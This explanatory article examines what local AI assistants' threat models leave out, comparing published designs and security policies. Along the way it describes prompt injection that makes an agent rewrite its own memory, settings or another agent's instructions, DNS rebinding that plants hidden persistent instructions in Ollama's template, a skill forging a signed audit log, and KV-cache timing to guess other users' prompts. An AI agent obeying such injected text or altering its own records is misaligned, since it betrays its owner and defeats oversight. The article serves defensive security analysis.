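# What single-user local AI systems do not defend against: RowHammer, side channels, kernel exploits and hostile co-tenants

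## What is a single-user local AI system, and what does its security rest on?

A single-user local AI system is a language model, together with any agent around it, that runs on one person's own computer and serves only that person. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly computes which token should come next until the answer is complete. An agent is software that carries out actions the model's output calls for, such as opening files or running commands. It passes the results back to the model and often keeps notes between conversations.

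Models of useful quality used to need data-centre hardware. Quantisation, which stores each of a model's numbers in fewer bits, now lets home computers run them, and free programs such as Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp need little setup. People usually run models locally for privacy. Designers' security claims for these systems usually exclude four kinds of attack: flipped bits in memory chips (RowHammer is the best-known method), leaks through shared parts of the processor, exploits of the kernel (the core of the operating system) or of the firmware beneath it, and hostile programs or users on the same machine. How much these exclusions matter depends on how much of the system relies on the parts they concern.

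### An example machine

The running example is a home desktop that has one owner, one user account and a consumer graphics card with its own memory. It runs Linux, though Windows and macOS have much the same layers under other names.

The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, used four quantised models whose files ranged from 2.8 to 9.1 gigabytes. One, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, is 5.6 gigabytes, or about five bits per parameter. The example machine's model file is about that size.

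An inference server loads the file and answers requests. In most local deployments, according to *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026), the server is a long-lived background program that listens on localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself, and chat windows, code editors and agents connect to it there. By default, llama.cpp's server listens on 127.0.0.1, which other computers cannot reach directly, and requires no key or password, according to Debian's manual page *LLAMA-SERVER(1)* (August 2026). Any program on the machine can therefore send it requests.

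The agent runs under the owner's ordinary account. It can read files and run commands, keeps an encrypted memory store on disk, and logs what it does. llama.cpp's server now includes experimental tools for reading, searching, writing and editing files and for running shell commands. They are off by default, and the manual page carries the warning "do not enable in untrusted environments". Once the owner turns them on, they run directly on the machine unless the owner also sets up a container to isolate them.

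### One prompt, from keyboard to disk

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise a letter from a clinic and remember the date of the appointment. The agent decrypts the relevant notes from its memory store, combines them with the request and a list of its tools, and sends everything to the server. The message passes between two programs on the computer and never leaves it.

The server unpacks the message, fits it into the model's template, and splits it into integer tokens. All of this happens on the main processor and in main memory, and it leaves copies of the text behind. Ibrahim and colleagues put a random marker into each prompt and searched the server's memory once the answer was complete. They found 13 or 14 readable copies of the marker after every request they measured. The copies built up as text buffers grew and moved and temporary objects were created and discarded, because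 the memory allocator kept the freed space without wiping it.

The embedding table then turns each integer into a list of numbers that the model can work with. Mainstream local software does this lookup on the main processor by default (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *I Know What You Said*), while the model's other layers can run on the graphics card, which does the heavy arithmetic. The card processes the whole prompt together, then produces the answer one token at a time, keeping intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, is in effect a numerical record of the conversation. By default it is in graphics memory beside the weights, although llama.cpp's server also saves the state of idle conversations in a main-memory cache of up to 8 gibibytes.

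The card returns each new token as an integer. The server converts it to text using a table in main memory and streams the text to the agent. If the text is a call to open the clinic's letter, the agent checks the call against its permissions, reads the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the server again. One request can go through this loop many times. At the end, the agent encrypts the new note, writes it to disk and adds a few lines to its log.

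Sensitive text can remain in main memory even when a graphics card does some of the work. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one such configuration, with Qwen3.5 running partly on a graphics card, and found nine markers in main memory after one request and the same nine after ten idle seconds. After they stopped the server, they found none in the regions they searched, but this does not establish that anything had wiped the physical memory.

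Programs differ in what they write to disk. In the default configuration tested, LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where they were still readable days later; changing one setting stopped this. Ollama left no such copies in the files examined. In llama.cpp's server, the option that saves prompts to a directory is off by default. An encrypted memory store can therefore be on the same disk as a plain-text copy of the same conversation. Even without such a copy, the decrypted notes and the store's key are in main memory while the agent is working.

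### What running locally removes, and what the assistant still claims

With a cloud assistant, the provider's computers receive every prompt in readable form. The provider can store the prompts, an employee or an intruder can read them, and a court can order their release. When the model runs at home, no provider receives the prompts. Gao and colleagues give the example of Samsung Electronics, which exposed confidential data to a cloud service in 2023 and then banned its employees from using generative AI tools.

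There is also some direct evidence that local programs keep prompts on the user's machine. Ibrahim and colleagues monitored the network during 205 Ollama sessions and saw no attempts to contact an outside machine. A similar test of LM Studio showed no outgoing prompts either. These results cover the model server in the versions and settings tested, but an agent that can run commands can send data out by itself.

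Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that local inference answers only the question of where computation occurs. It leaves open who assembles the context, which data the system keeps and what its actions disclose. An assistant like the one on the example machine usually comes with four claims about such matters, stated or implied:

1. Conversations stay private. Nobody but the owner reads the prompts, the answers or the stored notes.
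2. The model is unaltered. The weights that produce the answers are the weights that the publisher released.
3. The agent stays within its permissions. It opens only the files and runs only the commands that the owner has allowed, even when a document contains hostile instructions (prompt injection).
4. The logs are true. They record what the agent did, and nobody has edited them since.

Each claim rests on a mechanism. Encryption protects the memory store on disk. The owner can check the weights by computing their cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and comparing it with the publisher's. The agent's own code checks permissions. A log can be hash-chained, so that each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint and a later edit breaks the chain. *PerMIT* (2026) includes such a log in its design for protecting an agent's long-term memory.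 But someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute the chain and hide the change, unless a copy of the latest fingerprint is kept where they can't alter it.

### The layers underneath

The permission check is code inside an ordinary program. It might compare the path of a requested file with a list of allowed folders. The check is reliable only if no other program can change that list in the agent's memory, and process isolation provides that guarantee.

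A process is a running program, and it uses only virtual addresses. On machines with a memory management unit, the processor translates each one into a physical address in the memory chips, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* describes. The translation works in blocks called pages, usually of 4,096 bytes on a PC. For every process the kernel keeps a page table, which lists the physical page behind each virtual page and whether the process may write to it. If a page belonging to the agent does not appear in another program's table, that program has no address for it.

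The kernel stores page tables in main memory and prevents ordinary programs from writing to them. A program that could change the right bits in its own page table could point an entry at any physical page, including the agent's memory or the kernel's.

On a typical desktop, the kernel decides whether a program can open a file based on the user account the program runs under. Programs that run under the owner's account generally have the owner's rights to the owner's files, so a game can usually read the same documents as the agent. This is one reason to encrypt the memory store.

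Isolation between processes also has deliberate exceptions, because giving every program its own copy of everything would waste memory. The most important is the page cache, the part of main memory where the kernel keeps the contents of files that programs have read or written. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the cache is meant to avoid slow disk access on later reads, and normal reads, writes and memory mappings all go through it (*Page Cache*). Mapping a file into memory makes its cached pages appear at addresses inside a program, without a private copy.

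llama.cpp has loaded weights this way since 2023. Justine (2023), a volunteer on the project, reported that the change made loading 100 times faster and halved the memory it took, and pointed out that operating systems had long loaded program code by the same method. It remains the default. If two programs map the same weights file, their page tables lead to the same physical pages, a property that Google's *Streamlining LLM Inference at the Edge with TFLite* presents as an advantage of its own software. The weights on the example machine therefore exist in up to three places: the file on disk, the page cache, and graphics memory for the layers that run on the card. A hash check at download time covers the first.

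Shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs use, are another exception. The kernel keeps one copy of a library's code in memory, and every program that needs it reads the same pages. Weiss and colleagues verified that this holds for the code that turns tokens into text in llama.cpp and in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The tables that this code reads stay private to each process.

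The kernel maintains all these arrangements, so whoever controls the kernel controls every page table and every file permission. Security also rests on the graphics driver, the code that operates the graphics card, because its central part usually runs inside the kernel. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) describes the driver as the interface between ordinary programs and the physical card. Local models use this interface heavily, as do games and browsers. The card can also read and write main memory without going through the main processor (direct memory access), and the processor's page tables do not restrict this access. A separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU, limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, provided that the system has one and has set it up properly.

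The kernel depends on the firmware, which starts first and loads it, and on the hardware. It relies on memory to return the bits that programs wrote and on the processor to obey the page tables. The processor also has caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. (These are separate from the page cache, which is part of main memory.) Programs share some of these caches, and a read that misses them takes about ten times as long as one that hits, according to Gao and colleagues. Page tables control which data a program can read, but not how long a read takes.

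A fault low in this stack undermines the layers above it, however carefully the designers wrote them. A mistake in an upper layer, such as an error in the agent's list of allowed folders, does not change lower layers such as the page tables.

### Threat model, trusted computing base, residual risk

Security engineers write such dependencies down in a threat model, which states what a system protects, which attackers it protects against, what access they start with, and what assumptions the protection rests on. Chung and Badhe distinguish seven classes of attacker by starting access, including the author of a document that the assistant reads, an app with ordinary permissions, another user of the same computer, and malware without administrator rights. Showing that a system resists one class of attacker does not show that it resists a stronger one.

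The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. "Trusted" means that the claims depend on it, whether or not it deserves trust. On the example machine, it includes the agent's permission code, the kernel with its graphics driver, the firmware, the processor and the memory chips. For most of the claims, it also includes the inference server, and Debian counts about 349,000 lines of C++ in its llama.cpp package.

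Designers draw this line in quite different places:

- Ibrahim and colleagues assume that the operating system, the hardware and the cryptography work correctly unless an experiment says otherwise.
- In *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that controls what agents may do, the trusted computing base contains the host operating system, the Python interpreter and the storage that holds the records. An administrator with direct access to the database could alter the evidence there, so the design has to trust the administrator too.
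- *TZ-LLM* (2025) leaves the ordinary operating system out. It protects a model's weights on devices with Arm TrustZone, a processor feature that runs a small second operating system apart from the main one. The design trusts that small system, its driver for the AI accelerator, the inference software and the hardware.

An attack is out of scope when the threat model lists it without a claim that the system stops it. Excluding an attack can be reasonable. For instance, *TZ-LLM* excludes denial of service because an attacker who only stops the model from running learns nothing about its weights.

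Residual risk is the risk that remains once the defences are in place, including the risk from any attack that is out of scope but still possible. On the example machine, if a thief removes the disk while the computer is switched off, encryption keeps the memory store unreadable. It does not protect against a program that can read the agent's memory while the store is open. The owner still bears that risk even if the designer has declared such a program out of scope.

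## Which attacks do published designs leave out, and are their reasons good?

Most designers of personal AI assistants plan for hostile documents, over-broad permissions and sometimes malicious tools, but trust the kernel and the hardware. They disagree about who the attacker is, and an exclusion that makes sense against one attacker can leave a large gap against another.

### What the designs trust and exclude

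Chung and Badhe audit assistants built into operating systems. Their non-goals are kernel or root compromise, hardware side channels, and an operating-system provider that deliberately forges evidence or takes all the user's data. They explain only the last exclusion. A fully malicious provider could read local files, watch memory and ship a hostile update, which would amount to a compromise of the whole operating system. They therefore trust the provider's components and audit its defaults, documentation and later changes.

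*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis et al., 2026) studies an attacker who has no access to the machine but plants text in documents or web pages to make the agent that reads them corrupt its own memory, instructions or settings. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) presents a security layer between an agent and its model, tools and storage. This layer runs on top of the ordinary kernel and relies on it. The attacker considered in this paper can also supply a malicious tool that passes inspection and then starts other programs or opens files it never declared.

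Two research designs use hardware to shut out the operating system. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) keeps an assistant's long-term memory on a cloud provider's disks and processes it in enclaves, areas of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. Its attacker is the provider's own host. *Opal* is not a local system, but it discusses side channels in more detail than any other work in this comparison. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) runs models on simulated devices inside a protected virtual machine, using a processor extension called Arm CCA. Its attacker is the device's user, who may try to steal the model.

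The projects behind the software people actually install publish shorter statements. In early 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* limited vulnerabilities to bugs in the core code, the computation library, the Python package for model files, and the server. Within the server, it excluded the web interface, experimental features, features "not recommended for use in untrusted environments", and denial of service. The server's built-in tools for editing files and running commands were experimental, so flaws in them were excluded too. The policy made users responsible for untrusted models and inputs, data privacy, untrusted networks and multi-tenant machines. It placed hardware attacks under the multi-tenant heading and warned that side channels on graphics processors can leak data between programs. The project had narrowed the policy's scope in January 2026 by adopting *security* (2026), a change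 by the developer ngxson.

The *Security* page included with Ollama 0.9.0 gives an address for security reports and advises users to update, secure hosted instances and watch for unusual activity. It names no attacker and lists no exclusions, so owners cannot learn from it which attacks the program should resist.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can message through chat services. Its central program is called the gateway. The *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can change the gateway's files counts as a trusted operator. By default the agent runs commands on the host without asking, which the developers describe as intended. An earlier version of the *Security Policy* placed the host "within a trusted OS/admin boundary" and put all prompt injection out of scope. The trust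 model now puts prompt injection out of scope only if it doesn't bypass a policy, authentication or a sandbox.

The last three documents in the comparison come from smaller projects: Vocalance, a voice-control program (*Security Assumptions*); usb.plan.ai, an assistant that runs from a USB stick (*Security & threat model*); and Ódinn, a local agent runtime in public beta (*Threat model*).

| Design | Attacker | Trusted | Excluded |
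|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Badhe | Authors of content, apps, tool and cloud operators, other users, administrators, malware without root | The provider's components for mediation and updates | Kernel or root compromise, hardware side channels, a fully malicious provider |
| Chen and colleagues | Authors of content the agent reads | The kernel; monitoring and backup tools under a separate account | Direct host access, attacks on weights or training, control of both agent and defences |
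| Zou and colleagues | Authors of content, suppliers of malicious tools, impostors | The AgentKernel service, its identity registry, the host kernel's enforcement | Physical attacks, side channels, host kernel compromise |
| Kaviani and colleagues | The cloud host | The enclaves | Side channels inside enclaves, physical attacks, fault injection, denial of service |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | The device's user and all ordinary software, including the operating system | The hardware, two small firmware components, a verified system image | Physical and side-channel attacks |
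| llama.cpp | Not stated | Not stated | Experimental features, denial of service, tenant isolation, hardware attacks |
| OpenClaw | People who message the agent | The operator, and anyone who can edit the gateway's files | Hostile users on one gateway, prompt injection alone |
| Vocalance | Suppliers of altered downloads, programs that edit its data files | The audio input | Faked audio from an attacker with administrator or kernel powers |
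| usb.plan.ai | Whoever obtains the stick or intercepts its traffic | The host computer | Malware or a keylogger on the host |
| Ódinn | Models, web pages, tool output, extension metadata | The local operator and the folders assigned to it | Mutually hostile users without separate accounts, containers or machines |

RowHammer is nearly absent from this table. Only Kaviani and colleagues name fault injection. The others who discuss hardware mention side channels or physical attacks. RowHammer is strictly neither, because a program flips the bits by accessing memory, which changes data rather than leaking it and requires no physical contact with the machine. Most of these designers have therefore assumed that memory works correctly, without explicitly putting bit flips out of scope.

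Some designs also exclude a method of attack while keeping the attacker in scope, although the owner's loss is the same whichever method the attacker uses. Chung and Badhe include malware without root but exclude hardware side channels, so the same program is in scope when it opens the assistant's files and out of scope when it times the processor's cache. Zou and colleagues likewise assume that a malicious tool is running on the machine but that it leaves the kernel intact.

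Few of these documents justify their exclusions at length. The justifications they do give, or clearly rely on, come down to four.

### "An attacker with that power already has everything"

Someone could create a virtual microphone and feed Vocalance false commands, but its developers say this takes administrator rights or a malicious driver. An attacker with those rights can already run any program and change any file, so they conclude that the attacker has "nothing to gain by hijacking Vocalance". That conclusion holds for virtual microphones if the developers are right about the rights required. But it does not cover commands that an ordinary program plays through the speakers and the real microphone picks up.

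Chrome's developers apply the same reasoning to a much weaker attacker. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes "physically-local" attacks, meaning attacks by anyone who can log in as the user or run software under the user's account. Such a person can replace program files, change settings and read all the user's data, and the developers see no way for any application to defend against this. They also exclude attacks through an infected machine, even when the attacker is remote. They recommend disk encryption, separate accounts and screen locks instead. Microsoft's browser team also declines to reward reports of local attacks, as explained in *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*.

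In *The Chromium Security Paradox*, the browser company Island criticizes Chromium for often labeling local attacks out of scope. Island searched the public bug tracker for reports that had received the standard reply, but the number of such replies doesn't show that they were wrong. A better objection is that Chromium's premise depends on the operating system. On Windows, a program in an AppContainer sandbox can run for the user without all the user's rights, and Microsoft intends to fix flaws that let it escape. Chromium itself makes an exception for ChromeOS, where the browser is more closely tied to the system and can offer stronger guarantees about company policies.

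Chromium's developers keep some attacks that start with local code in scope. They may treat it as a vulnerability if a program can abuse a Chrome component to gain higher privileges, and they count some timing attacks as vulnerabilities too. These cases depend on whether the attacker gains something they did not already have. The policy of ModelAudit, a scanner for AI models, states this condition explicitly. It excludes an issue only if the attacker already has equivalent privilege on the machine and gains no escalation, persistence, movement to other systems or additional data. Bugs that someone with limited access could exploit on a shared machine stay in scope.

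On the example machine, whether that condition is met depends on the attacker. Whoever controls the kernel can read the agent's memory directly and would gain nothing by recovering the same prompts through cache timing, so it is reasonable to ignore side channels against that attacker. A program in a sandbox or under a second account starts with no access to the prompts, so it gains new access if it recovers them through the cache, as Gao and colleagues did with a local model's text. It gains far more if it flips bits in a page table and takes over the kernel. Anyone who says these programs "already have everything" is assuming that the attack has already succeeded.

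A program running under the owner's account can usually read the owner's documents and any plain-text log of prompts, so a side channel that reveals the same text adds little. The program still cannot read the contents of the encrypted memory store while it is closed, or control the kernel.

OpenClaw's treatment of agent memory has the same weakness. Its earlier policy rejected reports that required write access to the memory files, because anyone with that access had "already crossed the trusted operator boundary". But the attacker Chen and colleagues describe has no account on the machine and gets the agent, which is a trusted program, to edit the files.

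### Where Windows draws the line

Microsoft's position is the best-documented precedent because it determines which bugs get security updates. To decide, the company asks whether a flaw is severe enough and whether it violates a security boundary or security feature that Microsoft has committed to defend. Microsoft names ten boundaries for Windows, including those between users, processes, and virtual machines, and between ordinary programs and the kernel.

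Microsoft does not consider the step from administrator to the main Windows kernel a security boundary. Administrators can disable security features and remove updates, so Microsoft counts them as part of the trusted computing base. In its scale for rating bugs, Microsoft writes that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition".

In *Forget vulnerable drivers*, the security researcher Landau describes testing this policy in September 2022 by sending Microsoft working exploits for two flaws that together let a program with administrator rights into the kernel. Microsoft declined to patch them because the attack required those rights, and both still worked more than eleven months later. Landau thinks this is inconsistent, since Microsoft blocks known-vulnerable drivers by default to keep malware with administrator rights out of the kernel. SC Media's *Windows Update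 takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reports a related complaint that SafeBreach's researchers made in 2024. They found that such malware could downgrade parts of the kernel and then install a rootkit, which hides in the system and can neutralise its security controls.

Landau makes the stronger argument about what the attacker gains. Malware in the kernel can hide its processes, shut down protected security software, and read or write all physical memory, none of which an administrator's program can normally do. But Landau concedes that defending the kernel against administrators would be a continuing arms race, so Microsoft may be right that it can't guarantee that defense.

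Microsoft has narrowed the administrator exclusion since first listing it in 2019. In October 2024 it added security boundaries around the secure kernel, a small second kernel that virtualisation keeps apart from the main one, and around programs that run under the secure kernel's protection. In May 2026 it also committed to preventing an attacker with administrator rights from exporting certain protected keys in readable form. "Everything" therefore covers less on a current Windows machine than it did in 2019.

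Microsoft has also fixed a bug that its own test would have excluded. The company's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019) describes a report whose demonstration needed administrator rights. The engineers found no way to carry out the attack without those rights, but they were not confident that none existed, so they fixed the bug.

### "Another layer must fix it"

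An agent's developer cannot fix a processor or rewrite a graphics driver, so they must leave some defences to other layers of the system. This works only if those layers can provide the defences and do so on the machine running the agent.

Chen and colleagues tested how far an operating system can protect an agent's memory and settings. It could enforce limits, record changes and restore backups. But the agent has to update many of these files in normal use, and a malicious write can involve the same account, file and operation as a legitimate one. The file controls they tried either left other ways to make the change or, where they covered every operation tested, also blocked legitimate updates. Leaving this problem to the operating system does not solve it, because an ordinary file check lacks the context to tell malicious writes from legitimate ones.

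Sometimes the other layer has a defence that is switched off. llamafile is a program that packages a model with the software to run it. On Linux, it can sandbox its own server so that, once started, the server cannot open outgoing connections, write files or launch programs. According to Mozilla.ai's *Security* documentation, llamafile skips this sandbox whenever it loads software for a graphics card, because the drivers need access that the sandbox would block. The example machine would therefore lack this protection in the configuration its owner is most likely to use. The sandbox is also unavailable on Windows and macOS.

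Fixes can also take time. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. Five were still unpatched on 1 June 2026, including two memory errors in the server, and Cyera published its own patches for those five. The volunteers who maintain llama.cpp ask for at least 90 days to fix a reported flaw, and an agent that trusts the server remains at risk in the meantime.

Teams can also misunderstand who is responsible for a defence. Microsoft's Defender team relied on a Windows mechanism to protect its processes, but the company's security response centre regarded that mechanism as an extra layer of defence that it had no duty to repair. By Landau's account, the centre closed the report of a bypass without telling the Defender team.

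Chrome's developers, by contrast, took account of Spectre, a class of attacks in which a processor's guesses about upcoming work leak data. Although the flaw was in the hardware, they revised their own threat model and the defences of the processes that display web pages, as Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* sets out. Shostack + Friends' *Understanding Google's Post-Spectre threat model* highlights a passage saying that the problem may affect any software that runs code from several sources in one address space and tries to keep each source's code separate. OpenClaw loads plugins into the gateway's own process, but its developers treat plugins as trusted code and claim no boundary there. That position is consistent, but it leaves the owner to decide which plugins to trust.

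### "One user means no hostile neighbour"

Cloud providers have to assume that one customer may attack another. A home computer with one owner has no other customers, so the OpenClaw and Ódinn developers can reasonably tell mutually hostile users to run separate installations. But some programs on the computer may still be malicious.

Microsoft's list treats these as different problems. It has one boundary between users and others between processes and around sandboxed apps. Zou and colleagues also assume that an agent may run a malicious tool, which would be a hostile co-tenant under the owner's account. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the agent itself becomes a hostile co-tenant by carrying out a stranger's instructions with its own permissions.

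A system with a single owner can still have several users. OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. If the owner connects the agent to a family group chat, each member can direct it, even though only one person has an account on the computer.

Running an untrusted program in a container protects the host less than the word "container" may suggest. Windows Server Containers share the host's kernel, so Microsoft does not recommend them for separating hostile tenants. It recommends containers that run inside virtual machines instead.

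### "Defence costs too much for the likelihood"

This can be a good reason, but it depends on two estimates, and these designs rarely include both. None of the threat models in the table gives a probability for an excluded attack. Chung and Badhe state that their method does not estimate one.

Some defenses against timing attacks have much larger drawbacks than others. Websites can learn a user's browsing history by timing Chrome's cache. Chrome's developers could prevent this by bypassing the cache, but every page would then load more slowly. Another timing attack revealed which apps were installed on an Android phone, and to fix it they only had to add some randomness to the running time of one function. Excluding all timing attacks because of the drawbacks of defending against them would have ruled out this simple fix too.

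In the study by Abdollahi and colleagues, running a local model in a protected virtual machine raised the number of processor instructions by at most 22 per cent across eight models, including the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. No hardware with the feature existed at the time, so they counted instructions in a simulator that does not model caches or memory timing accurately, and they call the results preliminary. llamafile's sandbox may slow models on the example machine much more, since keeping it means giving up the graphics card.

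How likely an attack is depends on the attacker. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, although their attacker is the device's user, who has unlimited physical access to it. The same exclusion is easier to justify for an assistant that protects its owner, at least while the computer stays at home.

Kaviani and colleagues come closest to weighing each attack's likelihood against the effort of preventing it. Their design hides which stored records an assistant reads, because the cloud host can log every disk access without breaking into an enclave. They leave out attacks inside the enclave because they say current hardware makes them "substantially harder". They then list the attacks that remain, including cache timing and memory disturbance on graphics processors.

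## How can hostile code or a second user come to share a one-person machine?

Most of the attacks these designs exclude require the attacker's code to run on the machine. A designer who assumes one trusted user also assumes that every program running under that user's account is trustworthy, which is a much larger assumption. The example machine has one owner, but its software comes from many authors, and its agent reads text from anyone who can send the owner a letter or publish a web page.

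### Programs the owner installs

The owner may install the hostile code. The attacker in Weiss and colleagues' threat model is a program that looks harmless, such as a desktop app or a code-editor plugin, and has no special rights. It can time its own memory accesses, read the library code it shares with the model server, and send the server prompts. That was enough for the researchers to watch the processor's cache and reconstruct text the model wrote. On the example machine, the program would also have the owner's rights to ordinary files, but not the key to the memory store or control of the kernel.

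An agent skill can give its author more than that. A skill is an add-on that prepares an agent for a new task through written instructions, code or both. Ódinn's developers warn that unconfined extensions run as the same operating-system user as Ódinn itself. Such code would probably look for the assets they list as valuable: service credentials, login tokens, browser sessions, memory, private prompts, and the keys that sign the audit log. With those keys, a skill could forge the record of what it did. If the agent loads the skill into its own process, the skill can also read whatever the agent has decrypted, so encrypting the store on disk no longer helps. Ódinn checks the integrity of extensions, which should catch a substituted package but can't catch a skill that was malicious from the start.

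### Flaws in the inference software

An attacker may not need the owner to install anything if the model server mishandles its input. Cyera's researchers presented their ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities around the DEF CON 34 hacking conference in August 2026. They had looked for places where outside input reaches llama.cpp's C++ code, in which programmers manage memory by hand, examining calls from Android apps, web requests to the server, and the headers of model files.

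Two of the server flaws are rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Both depend on an optional setting that unloads the model after a period without requests. An owner might turn it on to free graphics memory for a game. A request can pass the check that the server is awake just before the main program frees the model's memory. The code handling the request then reads memory that may already hold other data, including some the attacker sent in other requests.

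In roughly one attempt in a hundred, Cyera's researchers made the server read from an address they had chosen. They did not go on to run their own code, which would also have required learning where the program's parts were in memory and building a fake vocabulary that survived the server's later reads. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* goes further than Cyera's demonstration and describes a flaw that lets a remote attacker run arbitrary code, though only by hitting a narrow window as the server goes to sleep. An attacker who ran code this way would have the rights of the account running the server, which on the example machine is the owner's.

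On Android, Cyera's researchers ran their own code by exploiting a flaw in a llama.cpp sample that many apps had copied. One part of the app could free the model's working memory while another part was still using it, for instance when the user left the chat screen. The researchers gained the app's rights, which are enough to read its private files but not to control the phone. The project replaced the sample in December 2025, but apps that still contain the old copy remain vulnerable.

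An attacker can also use a model file, because its header sets how much memory the program allocates and how far it reads. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes a related flaw that Cyera found in Ollama, called Bleeding Llama. A model file with false sizes makes the server read past the end of the allocated memory, which can leak the data stored there. The attacker gets data but doesn't gain control of the machine. The data may well include prompts, since Ibrahim and colleagues found many readable copies of each prompt in a model server's memory. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that the flaw affects versions before 0.17.1.

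### Text that the agent obeys

An attacker using prompt injection needs no prior access to the machine and gains whatever access the agent has. If the agent is allowed to run commands, it can download and start a program, giving the attacker the same access as the developer of a malicious app. If it is allowed only to read and write certain files, the attacker can do only that. The agent's permission check therefore matters more against prompt injection than against a hostile app, which never goes through that check.

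Even limited write access can have lasting effects. An agent's saved state includes its instructions, memories, settings and schedule of automatic tasks, all of which shape what it does later. Some of the edits Chen and colleagues consider change four bytes or fewer, such as switching a setting from false to true. An agent could read a hostile document on Monday and run an attacker's command on Friday, even if the owner deleted the document in between.

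An attacker could also use such a foothold to reach the hardware. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which injected text triggers a bug in a software library. The bug makes the machine repeatedly access neighbouring rows of memory, and the resulting RowHammer flips change the model's weights. The paper uses this chain to illustrate how attacks combine. Each step would need its own working flaw, so the chain is much less likely than an agent running a downloaded program. But anyone who excludes RowHammer from a threat model because it requires local code should also explain what stops the agent from fetching that code.

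### A port that every program can reach

Some sharing is deliberate, as with the model server's localhost port. File permissions do not protect the port, so a program running under a second account can usually connect to it even if that account is not allowed to open the owner's documents.

Through that connection, any program can use Ollama's interface to download, delete and create models without logging in, and it can write standing instructions for the models it creates. In a test described in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, one request without credentials deleted a model from the tester's own server.

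A web page can sometimes reach the port too. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another site's responses. In DNS rebinding, an attacker gets round this by pointing their own domain name at the victim's machine after the page has loaded, so the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that the technique could reach Ollama on Windows machines running NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for agents. Ollama checks where requests come from, but *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) explains that rebinding defeats the check when the server listens on an address other than localhost.

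The page can then rewrite the template that Ollama wraps around each prompt, adding hidden instructions that persist in every later conversation. The attacker needs no program on the machine. Because the attack can leave the weights unchanged, a hash check on them would still pass.

### Several people or several agents

A family computer has more than one user. If everyone logs in to the same account, the kernel treats them as one user. Separate accounts protect each person's files and processes, but one model server may accept requests from every account. If the owner opens the server to the home network so a phone can use it, every other device on that network may be able to use it too.

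Owners can also open the port by accident. Ollama's example command for Docker, a program that runs software in containers, makes the port reachable from other machines by default. Cornelißen warns that blocking the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not help, because Docker routes the traffic around it.

The harder problem arises when two people who do not trust each other share an agent designed for one trusted person. The agent can give each person a separate session, but the kernel does not distinguish between sessions. The agent opens files, runs commands and uses saved logins under the owner's account, whoever makes the request. If one person asks the agent to run a command that prints the other's session files, the kernel allows it because the owner's account is reading the owner's files. The memory store has one key, which the agent holds for both people, and either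 person can have the agent send mail from any mailbox it is logged in to.

To prevent this, the agent would have to check every tool call against the person who asked for it. That is feasible for a tool that reads a calendar, but a command line offers too many ways around the check. Ódinn's multi-user version separates people within the application, but its developers do not rely on that separation to protect users from hostile ones.

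Several agents can create the same problem for a single owner. Suppose one agent browses the web and another handles the owner's bank letters, both under the owner's account. Only the agents' own settings give them different permissions. If a web page takes control of the browsing agent and that agent can write files, the agent can change the other's instructions. The kernel allows this because both agents run under the same account.

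### Guessing another person's prompt from the response time

People who share a server can learn about each other's prompts from its response times, without opening a file. Servers often keep the KV cache from earlier prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored results and starts answering sooner. Someone who sends a guess and gets a fast reply learns that another user recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

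In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the timing gap on an Apple M4 computer running a 3-billion-parameter model in Ollama, which used llama.cpp. With a shared opening of 781 tokens, the first token of the answer took 1,861 milliseconds when the opening was new and 173 milliseconds when it was cached, a saving of about 2.2 milliseconds per token of the opening. Addagada's figures for a larger model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, work out at less than 0.06 milliseconds per token. Skipping this work saves more time on a slower machine, so a home computer may leak a clearer signal than a cloud server.

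How much a guesser can learn depends on what they already know. Addagada calculates that an unknown passage of 16 tokens has about 10<sup>83</sup> possible values, too many to guess. If the prompt follows a known template and only an eight-digit account number varies, there are 100 million possibilities, and testing one particular number takes a single request.

On a family computer, everyone's prompts begin with the same long text, which contains the agent's instructions and list of tools. A relative who knew that text and the usual wording of a request could test whether someone had asked about a particular clinic. At the M4's rate, correctly guessing ten more tokens would save about 22 milliseconds of prompt processing. The relative could reliably test each guess only once, because the test itself puts the guessed text in the cache.

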